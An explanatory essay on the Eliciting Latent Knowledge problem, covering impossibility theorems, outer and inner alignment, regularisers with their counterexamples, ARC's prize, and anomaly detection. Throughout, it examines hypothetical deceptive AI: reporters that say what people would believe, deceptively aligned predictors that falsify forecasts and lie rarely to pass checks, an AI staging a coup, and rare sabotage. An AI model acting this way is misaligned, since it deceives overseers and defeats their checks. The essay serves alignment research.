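Later work examines when a translation exists at all. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a strict definition for the simple case where a linear function turns the features of one ontology into those of another. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain them with different hidden variables, and gives conditions that guarantee a translation. It also collects evidence that concepts tend to converge. People understand one another, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations.

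This makes the most extreme mismatches look less likely than they did in 2021. But the SmartVault's AI could share most of our concepts and still lack the one we need to ask about. Even if a translation exists, training might not produce it, because a human simulator would do equally well on the data.

### Why labelling errors make matters worse

Real training labels, unlike those considered so far, contain mistakes, and some of these mistakes favour the human simulator. Suppose that in 20 of a million training episodes, a clever swap fools the people who write the labels. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, but the human simulator makes the same mistakes as the people and matches all million, so training favours it.

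The acceptable error rate in the labels depends on how much data is needed to train the reporter. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will do. If training takes a billion examples, the error rate might have to be below one in a billion.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope:

- Penalise an answer only if people are confident that some other answer is better. The direct translator then loses nothing in cases where people are unsure.
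- Train an AI critic to point out how people might be wrong, and leave out any episode on which they can no longer decide.
- Search for the few labels that have an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, and check those again or throw them away.

Christiano and colleagues expected errors in the labels to be easier to deal with than the tie between the two reporters, which would remain even with perfect labels. They report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier described essentially the same failure, was more concerned about the errors. If training inherently favored the direct translator, it would still do so with a small number of mistakes in the labels, so they chose to look for such a bias first.

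### The difficulty as a theorem

Friedl and colleagues state the argument mathematically, using a *causal influence diagram* to describe training. This is a Bayesian network whose arrows point from causes to effects, with two extra kinds of node, one for the agent's decisions and one for its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable's value when it decides.

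They use the example of an agent that checks computer code. Four nodes matter:

- Y is whether the code is correct.
- D is the agent's verdict.
- E is the verdict of the evaluator, here a human engineer.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D and E agree and 0 otherwise.

There is no arrow from Y to U, because the developers can only reward an answer for being true as far as the evaluator can tell. In training, the engineer can tell whether the code is correct, so rewarding agreement with E also rewards the truth. Later, the agent may meet code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, and then E and Y can differ.

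Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess an *evaluation simulator*. It is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a machine. Its goal is "match E", whereas an honest agent's goal is "give the most probable value of Y". They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that occurs in training.

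The paper's first result, Lemma 1, applies to any two goals of this kind. It has three assumptions: the training environment is ambiguous between the goals; in some situation outside training, all the behaviour that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first; and training may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. Under these assumptions, training for the first goal may produce an agent that competently pursues the second one outside training. The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere. In training, this agent also behaves optimally for the first goal, so training may produce it.

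### Perfect feedback is not enough

The impossibility theorem for ELK applies the lemma to honesty. It has four conditions:

- The reward depends on whether the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator never makes a mistake in training.
- There is at least one situation outside training in which it does.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that behave optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

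Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The wider framework also assumes that each question asks for the value of a single variable, that the agent and the developers have the same variables and understand the question in the same way, and that the agent doesn't misperceive what it observes. It further assumes that the evaluator has a correct model of the world and errs only because it sees too little. Friedl and colleagues themselves call this last assumption overly optimistic.

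These last assumptions favour the developers, which makes the result more worrying. The theorem leaves out ontology mismatch, yet training can still go wrong. The agent could understand "diamond" exactly as we do and still tell us what we would have believed. Friedl and colleagues add that if the agent had no variable corresponding to the question, it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

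The theorem relies mainly on its fourth condition, that training may produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. Given that condition, we only need to show that one of these agents is dishonest, and the SmartVault example had already made that plausible. The theorem is still useful because it clarifies which conditions a successful method has to break.

### Predictable mistakes make dishonesty optimal

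The companion theorem covers an evaluator that does make mistakes in training. It is stronger in one respect, because it doesn't assume indifference. It assumes instead that the mistakes are *learnable*, meaning that for some question, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Every agent that behaves optimally in training is then dishonest about that question.

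In the example of the jammed wind gauge, the agent puts the chance of wind on a wet day at 80 per cent. But if the developers grade answers against the gauge, only "no wind" earns the reward.

Random mistakes are less harmful. Suppose the developers check the weather properly but record the wrong result on a random 5 per cent of days. On a wet day they will record wind with a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 77 per cent. "Windy" is still the answer most likely to be rewarded, so the agent does best by being honest.

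We can call the agent dishonest only if we know what it believes, and to establish that, Friedl and colleagues again rely on the theorem by Richens and Everitt. The companion theorem is therefore subject to the same conditions. It holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best behaviour depends on the facts and the answer doesn't change the world. The impossibility theorem doesn't require these conditions, because to prove it, one only has to show that a suitable dishonest agent exists.

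Real agents also don't behave optimally in training, and may never notice a mistake that the evaluator makes only rarely. A more capable agent is more likely to notice it, so the same set of labels could become less safe as AI systems improve.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility theorem establishes what could happen, but not how likely it is. It would hold even if training produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000, as long as the developers couldn't rule out the remaining case. Experiments can measure how often honesty carries over to harder questions.

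Developers can also try to remove one of the conditions. They could improve the evaluator until it makes no mistakes, which is the aim of attempts to get better data, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a variant in which a language model is trained under evaluators of varying quality and then has to answer as if for an ideal one. But no evaluator in training was ideal, so the model might still give the answer that the best of them would have believed.

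The indifference condition looks easier to break, because real training procedures don't pick at random from all the agents that behave well. They may favour simple or fast ones. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that would fall more heavily on the human simulator than on the other reporter.

The theorem also doesn't cover training that uses information about the model's internal computations. Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a rule that turns situations into behaviour, so two agents that always behave alike in training count as equally good, even if their internal computations are quite different. In the SmartVault, the direct translator uses the nodes that track the diamond, while the human simulator needs only the actions and the footage. Developers who could see which nodes a reporter uses might tell the two apart before the vault faced a perfect fake.

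## Which part of the problem is outer alignment and which is inner?

The human simulator does well in training and then gives wrong answers when it matters. Alignment researchers usually sort such failures into two kinds. *Outer alignment* is about whether the training objective would give the designers what they want if a system fully achieved it. *Inner alignment* is about whether the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations unlike those in training. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with the other.

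### Two gaps between people and the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction between outer and inner alignment. It begins with the example of a bottle cap, which someone designed to keep water in a bottle but which doesn't search for ways to do so. Many neural networks are similar in that training has shaped them to do well at a task, but they don't search for anything themselves.

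Training could also produce a network that runs its own search, for example by comparing possible plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). They call the standard it uses to judge the options its *mesa-objective*. The developers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training, which keeps whatever standard led to good results.

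The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the designers want and the training objective, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective.

Suppose developers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and reward it for reaching a door. An agent that heads for anything red gets as much reward as one that heads for doors. If the developers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, it may navigate skilfully to the furniture. The reward was right, so this is a failure of inner alignment. If a faulty sensor had also rewarded the agent for reaching pictures of doors, and the agent had learned to stop at pictures, that would have been a failure of outer alignment.

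Strictly speaking, this definition of inner alignment covers only networks that search. The broader definition at the start of this section also covers a network that has learned to turn towards red without searching.

### Four ways to fail

Predicting and acting are separate jobs, and each can fail in both ways. Suppose a ferry company trains one AI system to forecast the waves and another to plan the crossings:

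- **The reward pays for what evaluators believe.** The company grades forecasts against the harbour master's estimates. He stands on the pier and underestimates the swell in rough weather, so on rough days the forecaster earns most by repeating his mistake.
- **The predictor learns something other than honest reporting.** The company grades forecasts against an accurate buoy instead. Every training day was calm, so the harbour master's estimate always matched the buoy, and the forecaster learned to predict his estimate. It goes on doing so in a storm, when he underestimates the swell.
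- **The rule for scoring plans is wrong.** The forecasts are honest, but plans get points only for punctuality. The planner sends a ferry through waves that everyone knows will injure passengers.
- **The agent does not pursue the rule.** Plans get points for bringing passengers safely to the terminal. In training, the terminal always stood next to a lighthouse, and the planner learned to head for the lighthouse. When the terminal moves, it brings the passengers safely to the wrong place.

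Different methods address each failure:

| | Outer: the objective is wrong | Inner: the system learns something else |
|---|---|---|
| **System that predicts** | Better-informed evaluators; payments that depend on what actually happens | Training that favours honest reporters; reading the system's internal activity; tests of whether honesty carries over to harder questions |
| **System that acts** | Scoring rules that use honest answers about what a plan will do | Checks on the agent itself, and limits on what it can do |

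A failure in the top row can cause one in the bottom row. In the SmartVault, people score plans by the reporter's answers. If the reporter is a human simulator, a plan that swaps the diamond for a perfect fake gets the highest score. The acting system then has a bad scoring rule, even though the developers only wanted to keep the diamond safe. Researchers therefore often discuss ELK as part of outer alignment, even when the reporter failed because of inner misalignment.

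The last failure can happen even if everything else works. It plays a small role in the SmartVault because people write the procedure that searches for plans. It matters more when developers train the acting system itself, as they do with agents built on language models.

### Why the human simulator is hard to classify

If every label in the reporter's training data is correct, the human simulator could count as either an outer or an inner alignment failure, depending on how we define the training objective.

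The failure is inner if we take the objective to be matching this particular list of correct answers. There is nothing wrong with the list, and the reporter has learned the wrong rule from it, like the agent that learned to look for red things. But we could also take the objective to be matching what people conclude after watching the footage, since that is how the labels were produced. The human simulator does this perfectly in every situation, even when people are fooled, so the failure would then be outer. Christiano and colleagues lean towards the second view, remarking that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

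The training data cannot show whether the problem is one of outer or inner alignment, because both objectives score every answer in it the same. Under the strict definition, the human simulator might not count as an inner failure either, since it can work out what people would believe without pursuing any goal.

Errors in the labels favour the human simulator on the list itself, so the objective is wrong on either reading.

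The remedies are just as hard to classify. Developers could add a penalty to the training objective that is larger for the human simulator. Changing the objective sounds like outer alignment, but their purpose is to control which of two equally accurate reporters training finds, and that sounds like inner alignment.

Christiano said in an interview that he doesn't think one can look at a system and point to its outer and inner parts (quoted in Alex Turner, 2022, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*). He mostly uses the terms to describe a two-step plan in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want well enough, then build a system that has adopted it.

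### What a solution to ELK would contribute

Christiano and colleagues believe that a solution to ELK that works no matter how the AI thinks could complete the first step of such a plan and help with the second.

They illustrate the first claim with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and to score each cake from 1 to 10. Once the AI, called Cakey, is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. Developers would like to have Cakey's knowledge without Cakey. The proposal goes roughly as follows:

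1. Search for instructions that would let people, with AI assistance, bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The best instructions may be impossible to understand, such as "run this physics simulation". Use ELK to find out what the simulation implies about things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. Have people use these answers to score possible futures, with a rule that favours keeping humans safe and leaving the hard decisions to them.
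4. Train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues expect much of the difficulty to lie in the second step. Without it, people could have excellent forecasts of everything their cameras will show and still reward a coup. They also think the questions in this step would be ordinary ones with clear answers, so narrow elicitation would be enough. But the first step relies on imitative generalisation, which they call speculative, and they say every step has many potential problems.

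Even if all four steps worked, the new AI might behave well in training and seek power afterwards. This is an inner problem, and they give two reasons why work on ELK would help with it. First, the two problems have the same form. An honest reporter and a human simulator do equally well in training, as do an AI that shares its designers' goals and one that only pretends to, so in both cases developers need something other than the training score to favour the right one. Second, developers might be able to learn what a dangerous agent knows without building it, as in the first step of the Cakey proposal.

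The first reason is suggestive, but a method that solves one of these problems might not solve the other. For example, a penalty on computation might work against the human simulator because simulating people takes a lot of computation. It would not help against an agent that pretends to share its designers' goals if pretending took very little computation.

### From honest answers to the right goal

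There is a shorter argument that anyone who is optimistic about ELK should also be optimistic about outer alignment. It starts with *value learning*, in which developers train an AI to work out what people want and then make that the goal of a system that acts. That system also needs a world model, and one that predicts people accurately presumably represents what they want. The system would therefore contain two copies of human values, one in its goal and one in its world model.

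The copy of human values in the world model should be easier to obtain. Developers can train a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happens, but they have no list of correct human values to train on. So they could train a very good predictor, extract its information about what people want, turn this into a *utility function* that scores each outcome, and train an agent to achieve high scores.

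This plan assumes that predicting people well requires a model of their values, which may be false if people mostly act on short-term habits or give inconsistent answers about what is good. "What people really want" is also far too vague a question for narrow elicitation, so the plan needs a way to build a good enough utility function from answers to simple questions, such as whether anyone has tampered with a sensor. Christiano and colleagues have only a speculative proposal for this.

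A further objection is that an agent trained on the right utility function might still pursue something else. One reply is that the utility function comes from the world model, so it should keep giving sensible scores in new situations as long as the world model keeps making good predictions. Even if so, the agent might not keep trying to achieve high scores. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a different goal, even though the reward was still correct.

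Developers could keep training the agent while it is in use, so that if it pursues a wrong goal, it gets less reward and training corrects it. This would help in CoinRun, but not with an agent that behaves well until it can take control, because such an agent earns full reward until training can no longer correct it. So the argument is a reason to be more hopeful about the scoring rule, but not about whether the agent will follow it.

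### Predictors that learn and optimise

The inner problem can also arise inside the predictor. The SmartVault's predictor was simple in that it only did inference in a fixed Bayesian network. Christiano and colleagues call finding the right translation for such a predictor *ontology identification*. They tentatively see a second main difficulty in *learned optimisers*, trained models that themselves learn or search for something.

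Suppose a thief brings a new kind of drone, and the predictor trains a small model of how it flies in order to forecast the footage. The small model might represent that the drone is carrying the diamond. The reporter has no translation for this new model, so it would need to find one while the system is running, which it could do by training a small reporter of its own. But the simplest way to train that small reporter is to reward answers that people would give, and this could produce another human simulator. The developers would then have the same problem inside the system, where they can't directly apply whatever method they use on the outside.

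A predictor might also have an inner model that selects which calculations to run on a scratchpad. Its knowledge could then be in both the inner model and the calculations, and the developers would have to elicit it from both.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three responses:

- Find the inner model and give it to people in a form they can use, so that they can apply ELK to it directly.
- Require the system to provide evidence that each answer is good, which might give it a reason to solve ELK for its own inner models.
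- Change nothing, and hope that a good solution to ELK also works on the inner models. They are sceptical of this, because a powerful system that reasons about how to score well would probably know which questions could never have come up in training, and might answer those quite differently.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu worked on ontology identification first because they expected any solution for learned optimisers to build on it. They did not know whether it made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. They also warned that research which assumes away either ontology identification or learned optimisers could miss important problems that fall between the two. For large enough models with learned optimisers, they expected that the practical methods they had in 2021 would almost certainly fail.

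### How a deceptive predictor would behave

The most worrying learned optimiser is one that understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

If training accidentally produced a predictor whose goal was to get the diamond out of the vault, it would predict the footage accurately and answer questions honestly during training, because mistakes would lead gradient descent to change it and perhaps remove its goal. It would even report a theft that the people watching had missed, if it expected someone else to know about it, whereas a human simulator would not. So a test in which an operator secretly knows the truth could catch a human simulator and still miss a deceptive predictor.

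Once the vault was in use, the predictor could influence which plan people chose. It could forecast an empty pedestal for every plan that would stop the thief, and a safe diamond for the plan that would let the thief in. People could check only the forecast for the plan they chose, and by then the diamond would be gone.

This is worse than the original SmartVault problem, where the predicted pictures were accurate and only the answers about them were wrong. Here the pictures may be false too. A direct translator would still expose the plan, because it reports what the predictor believes rather than what it outputs. But the developers would have to train the translator on the internal computation of a system that has a reason to mislead them.

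The predictor would also need to tell training from use. A question about events after the end of training, or about a plan too dangerous to have been a test, could show that it was in use. Without such a clue, it could lie very rarely to avoid being caught. If it lied in one case out of 10,000, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random checks (0.9999 to the power of 1,000).

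None of this shows that training would produce such a goal, and some researchers expect such goals to be easiest to avoid in systems trained only to predict. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood.

### Is the distinction a good guide?

Turner thinks splitting alignment into an outer and an inner problem makes it harder than it needs to be. He criticises the plan of finding an objective that is safe to optimise and then building an AI that cares only about that objective.

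Suppose developers who want diamonds build a procedure that evaluates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and they succeed in making the AI care about high evaluations. Because the AI cares about evaluations, not diamonds, it has a reason to look for plans that the procedure overrates. The developers therefore need a procedure that the AI can't game, even though it may be much cleverer than they are. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such objective can be gamed. He would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds themselves.

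Turner argues that the reward doesn't have to describe the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws aren't what the trainer ultimately wants, but the treat helps produce the behaviour that is.

Turner's other evidence comes from people. The brain has circuits that reward us for things like sugar, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to set off those circuits. By the standard of inner alignment, the soldier's love for his friends is a failure. Yet according to Turner, every known case in which values compatible with ours developed was a failure of this kind.

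Turner also writes a dialogue with an imaginary defender of the distinction. The defender says that developers have much more control over the reward than over what a network learns from it, and that some objectives are at least harder to exploit than others. Turner grants the first point but replies to the second that strong enough optimisation will still exploit small flaws. The defender adds that nobody understands training well enough to predict which values it will produce. Turner agrees that a precise theory is unlikely to arrive in time, but points out that people trying to build an inner-aligned AI have the same problem, because they also need training to produce a very particular kind of network. He accepts the usual approach for chess, where a win is easy to define and reward.

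A more modest version of the two steps avoids some of these objections. Developers could first specify good behaviour and then make sure that the trained system also behaves well enough in new situations, whatever its goals are. Those goals would not have to involve the reward. This is only one way to divide the work, but it still separates mistakes in the specification from mistakes in what the system learned.

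Thinking of the reward as a tool helps with ELK because developers then don't have to decide whether the human simulator is an outer or an inner alignment failure. They only need to know which reporter their training will produce and how to make it produce the direct translator.

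## Can the honest answer be made the easiest one to learn?

If two reporters answer every training question equally well, developers can still favour one of them by scoring something besides the answers. A *regulariser* is an extra term in the training objective that penalises some property of the model, such as its size. Training then minimises

errors on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the direct translator (which reports what the predictor has worked out) and the human simulator (which reports what people would believe) make equally few errors. The reporter with the lower penalty therefore wins, however small λ is. Training would then no longer be indifferent between the two, as the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties and found a counterexample to each.

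### A penalty on complexity

A direct translator may take less information to specify than a human simulator, so a penalty on complexity could favour it. The translator only has to define people's concepts in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain people's whole model of the world, including how the things in it affect one another. Developers could apply such a penalty by keeping the reporter's parameters small or by stopping training early.

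Whether the translator really is simpler depends on the predictor. Suppose people have 10,000 concepts, and it takes 1,000 bits to describe each one and its connections to the rest. The human simulator then takes 10 million bits, whatever the predictor looks like. For each concept, the translator has to list the nodes of the predictor that make it up. Picking out one node among a million takes about 20 bits, so with ten nodes per concept the translator takes 2 million bits. In a bigger predictor each node takes more bits to pick out, and a concept may be spread over more nodes:

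| Nodes in the predictor | Bits to pick out one node | Nodes per concept | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 10 | 2 million bits | 10 million bits |
| 1 billion | 30 | 100 | 30 million bits | 10 million bits |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 1,000 | 400 million bits | 10 million bits |

For the two larger predictors, the penalty favours the human simulator.

Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, helps the translator, which then needs only one concept. That concept takes 40,000 bits even with the largest predictor in the table, while the simulator still needs most of people's model to guess what they would conclude. But if the concept were spread over more than 250,000 nodes, the simulator would again take fewer bits. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how complicated a translation can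 become. In their example, a predictor represents the world as physical fields and somebody asks how many people are in the room. They admit that the example isn't realistic and that the physical world's complexity is finite.

### A penalty on computation time

Developers could penalise slow reporters, because the human simulator has to do inference in people's entire network to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look the answer up. A very large predictor is a problem for this approach too, since with 10 trillion nodes even a lookup may mean reading very many of them. However, the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as the predictor grows.

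The penalty fails if the training questions are too easy. If people's network never has to solve a hard problem in training, the human simulator still needs little computation, while the translator needs more. Adding hard problems doesn't necessarily help. A well-encrypted message, for example, would stump both reporters because nobody can read it without the key. Developers would need questions that are hard to answer from the evidence people have but that the predictor has already answered while predicting the footage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would provide such questions, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the one about complexity.

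### A penalty on waiting for the footage

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that reads only the final footage is suspect. Developers could penalise a reporter for all the computation the predictor needs to produce whatever the reporter reads. The penalty would also have to include the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read the predictor's inputs and redo the whole prediction itself.

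Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" once the predictor has computed events up to the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the predictor to reach the rip, because until then it isn't clear that people will notice.

A thief might also work in the opposite order, first rigging the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and stealing the diamond later, if at all. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can predict what people will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will stay. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond will stay *or* that people will think so finishes sooner than one that has to determine whether the diamond will stay. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favours the dishonest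 reporter.

### A penalty on working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether nodes 38 and 187 have the same value, a test that would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing a reporter in proportion to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers.

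A bad reporter can get round this by memorising the predictor. It simulates people if the predictor it is given matches its stored copy and outputs nonsense otherwise, so it works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score. Storing the copy takes up parameters, but a penalty on complexity may not prevent this, because even an enormous predictor can have a short description. For example, a simulation of physics may have a node for every atom, all governed by the same few laws. A predictor like this could be easy to memorise but hard to translate, which would let the bad reporter avoid both penalties.

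### A penalty on inconsistent answers

Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across situations. Suppose two plans are almost identical and both tamper with the camera, but only one does so visibly. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the visible case, people may suspect that it is telling them what they would have noticed anyway. To avoid a penalty, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible situations without knowing which ones people will compare, and that might be more work than telling the truth.

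Christiano and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. First, some false story probably passes every consistency check, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to find the truth. Second, how much work it takes to invent that story depends mostly on what people believe, so with a large enough predictor, inventing it could take less work than translating. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may yet give the translator a large advantage.

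### The forecasts and the prize

Despite the five counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic in December 2021. They had first suspected that no training objective could favour the translator at all, but several now seemed to in the simplest cases. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The group expected significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

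ARC then asked the public for help. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample published so far. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), 197 proposals came in. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal only had to force ARC to think of a new counterexample, and ARC found one for each of the main winning ideas:

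- **Reward reporters whose answers help another AI**, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. True answers should be useful. But a dishonest reporter could pass on information in code, through its choice of words or through made-up answers about things people can't check, such as events on the far side of the Moon.
- **Penalise sudden changes in the answers.** Suppose a thief puts up the fake screen faster and faster, until it appears between two frames of the video. The human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", and the translator doesn't. But this assumes that small changes inside the predictor mean small changes in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes everything.
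- **Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors.** An honest reporter for a simple predictor might need only small updates to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason. But a stronger predictor may begin to model the world in an entirely new way, and simulating people could be simpler than translating the new model.

Most proposals explored ideas that ARC had already considered. By November 2022, Christiano was working on a different approach. It is debatable whether this counts as the major progress he had forecast, but it wasn't a solution, and ARC still has none in 2026. The 50 per cent forecast remains open because nobody has shown that a solution is impossible. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

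### Checking for unusual reasons

The new approach, which Christiano (2022) described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, doesn't need a reporter. It asks whether the predictor expects to see a diamond for the usual reason:

1. Collect episodes in which the camera shows the diamond and people are sure that it is really there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond in these episodes. In words, it might be that the diamond stays on its pedestal and reflects light into the lens.
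3. For each new plan, check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.
4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

A fake screen produces the same picture in a different way, so it should raise the alarm. Introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) said such a method is appealing because it might detect bad behaviour even if nobody knows exactly what that behaviour would look like.

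Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while running. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's approach, points out that this treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior far more than others. ARC wants to look for anomalies only in the features that explain the model's success, such as the product of three particular activations.

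### Explanations that are weaker than proofs

An algorithm can use such an explanation only if the explanation is a mathematical object. A proof would be too strict a requirement, so ARC looked to the informal arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof. Many of these rely on a *presumption of independence*, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

Some pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Around one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, both would be prime about once in 190 cases. A better argument takes into account that n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, which raises the estimate. This reasoning also suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which nobody has proved. ARC calls arguments of this kind *heuristic explanations*. They give an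 estimate that further arguments can change.

ARC also relies on a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. A trained network is a mathematical object, so ARC hopes that a computer could find an explanation of the network's behaviour while training it. A program could use this explanation even though people could not read it.

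### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The same explanations might also show how often a model would do something terrible. If an agent sabotages its work once in a billion tasks, ten million tests have about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. *Low-probability estimation* is an attempt to calculate this risk from the network's internal workings. Suppose the agent commits sabotage only when some internal quantity exceeds 6, and analysis of the network shows that this quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the quantity follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 6 about once in a billion cases. This estimate requires no examples of sabotage, but it could be wrong by a factor of thousands if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

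ARC tested the idea by estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models. Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that the method inspired by heuristic explanations did better than random sampling, but no better than *red-teaming*, searching for inputs that cause the behaviour. Random sampling is a weak baseline for very rare events because it nearly always estimates their probability as zero. Developers already use red-teaming, so they have little reason to switch based on this result. In theory, red-teaming can fail where an analysis of the network would not, for instance if an agent waits for a password that no tester could guess.

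### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to simpler networks. In 2025 it reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* describes. ARC conjectures that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" method estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does, on average over networks with random parameters. It calls this the *matching sampling principle*.

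The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble those already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic method might start from the heuristic argument that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another. The 1,000 results then provide no information about the other numbers, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

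This caution makes sense for an agent that may give good answers only when it thinks somebody is testing it.

ARC's best result so far is for basic layered networks with random parameters. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and further statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. It reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. But random networks have learned nothing, and for trained networks ARC wants to learn an "advice string" that describes their structure. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on the agenda, says this should happen in parallel with training and on the same computing budget. *A Mike's-Eye View* says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

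### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: finding explanations* (2025), he doubts the no-coincidence principle and writes that a formal language for heuristic arguments would be a revolution in mathematics. His main worry is what he calls *empirical regularities*. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the network explains the pattern further. Some facts therefore have to be taken as given in an explanation. If "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" can also be taken as given, the explanation will not reveal the deception it was meant to detect.

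A search for the best explanation can also explain too much. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity is responsible for both, and the search could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it got to the model's motives. The search might also settle for an explanation in terms of goals, as people do when they say there is food in the shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. For example, "The vault's AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is good at its job" explains the camera image equally well whether the diamond is safe or stolen.

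Matolcsi also expects anomaly detection to raise many false alarms. If a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots and the vault's AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own, the diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the original episodes. A detector that looks for unusual reasons could also miss a betrayal, because a power-seeking agent might behave well in training and betray people later for the same reason.

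One of ARC's researchers replied in 2025 that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most, and later agreed that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities. Under a further reply from ARC in 2026, an explanation may now assume facts about the outside world, but it has to account for everything the network computes. An explanation of a chess program, for example, should predict how much losing the queen lowers the chance of winning more accurately than a set of test games would. ARC no longer accepts "The model always behaves nicely" as a basic fact, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. Instead of choosing which behaviours to explain, ARC now wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that can answer typical questions about it. This makes the plan easier to test, but ARC acknowledges that it also makes the plan more ambitious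 and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps.

### ARC's plan in 2026

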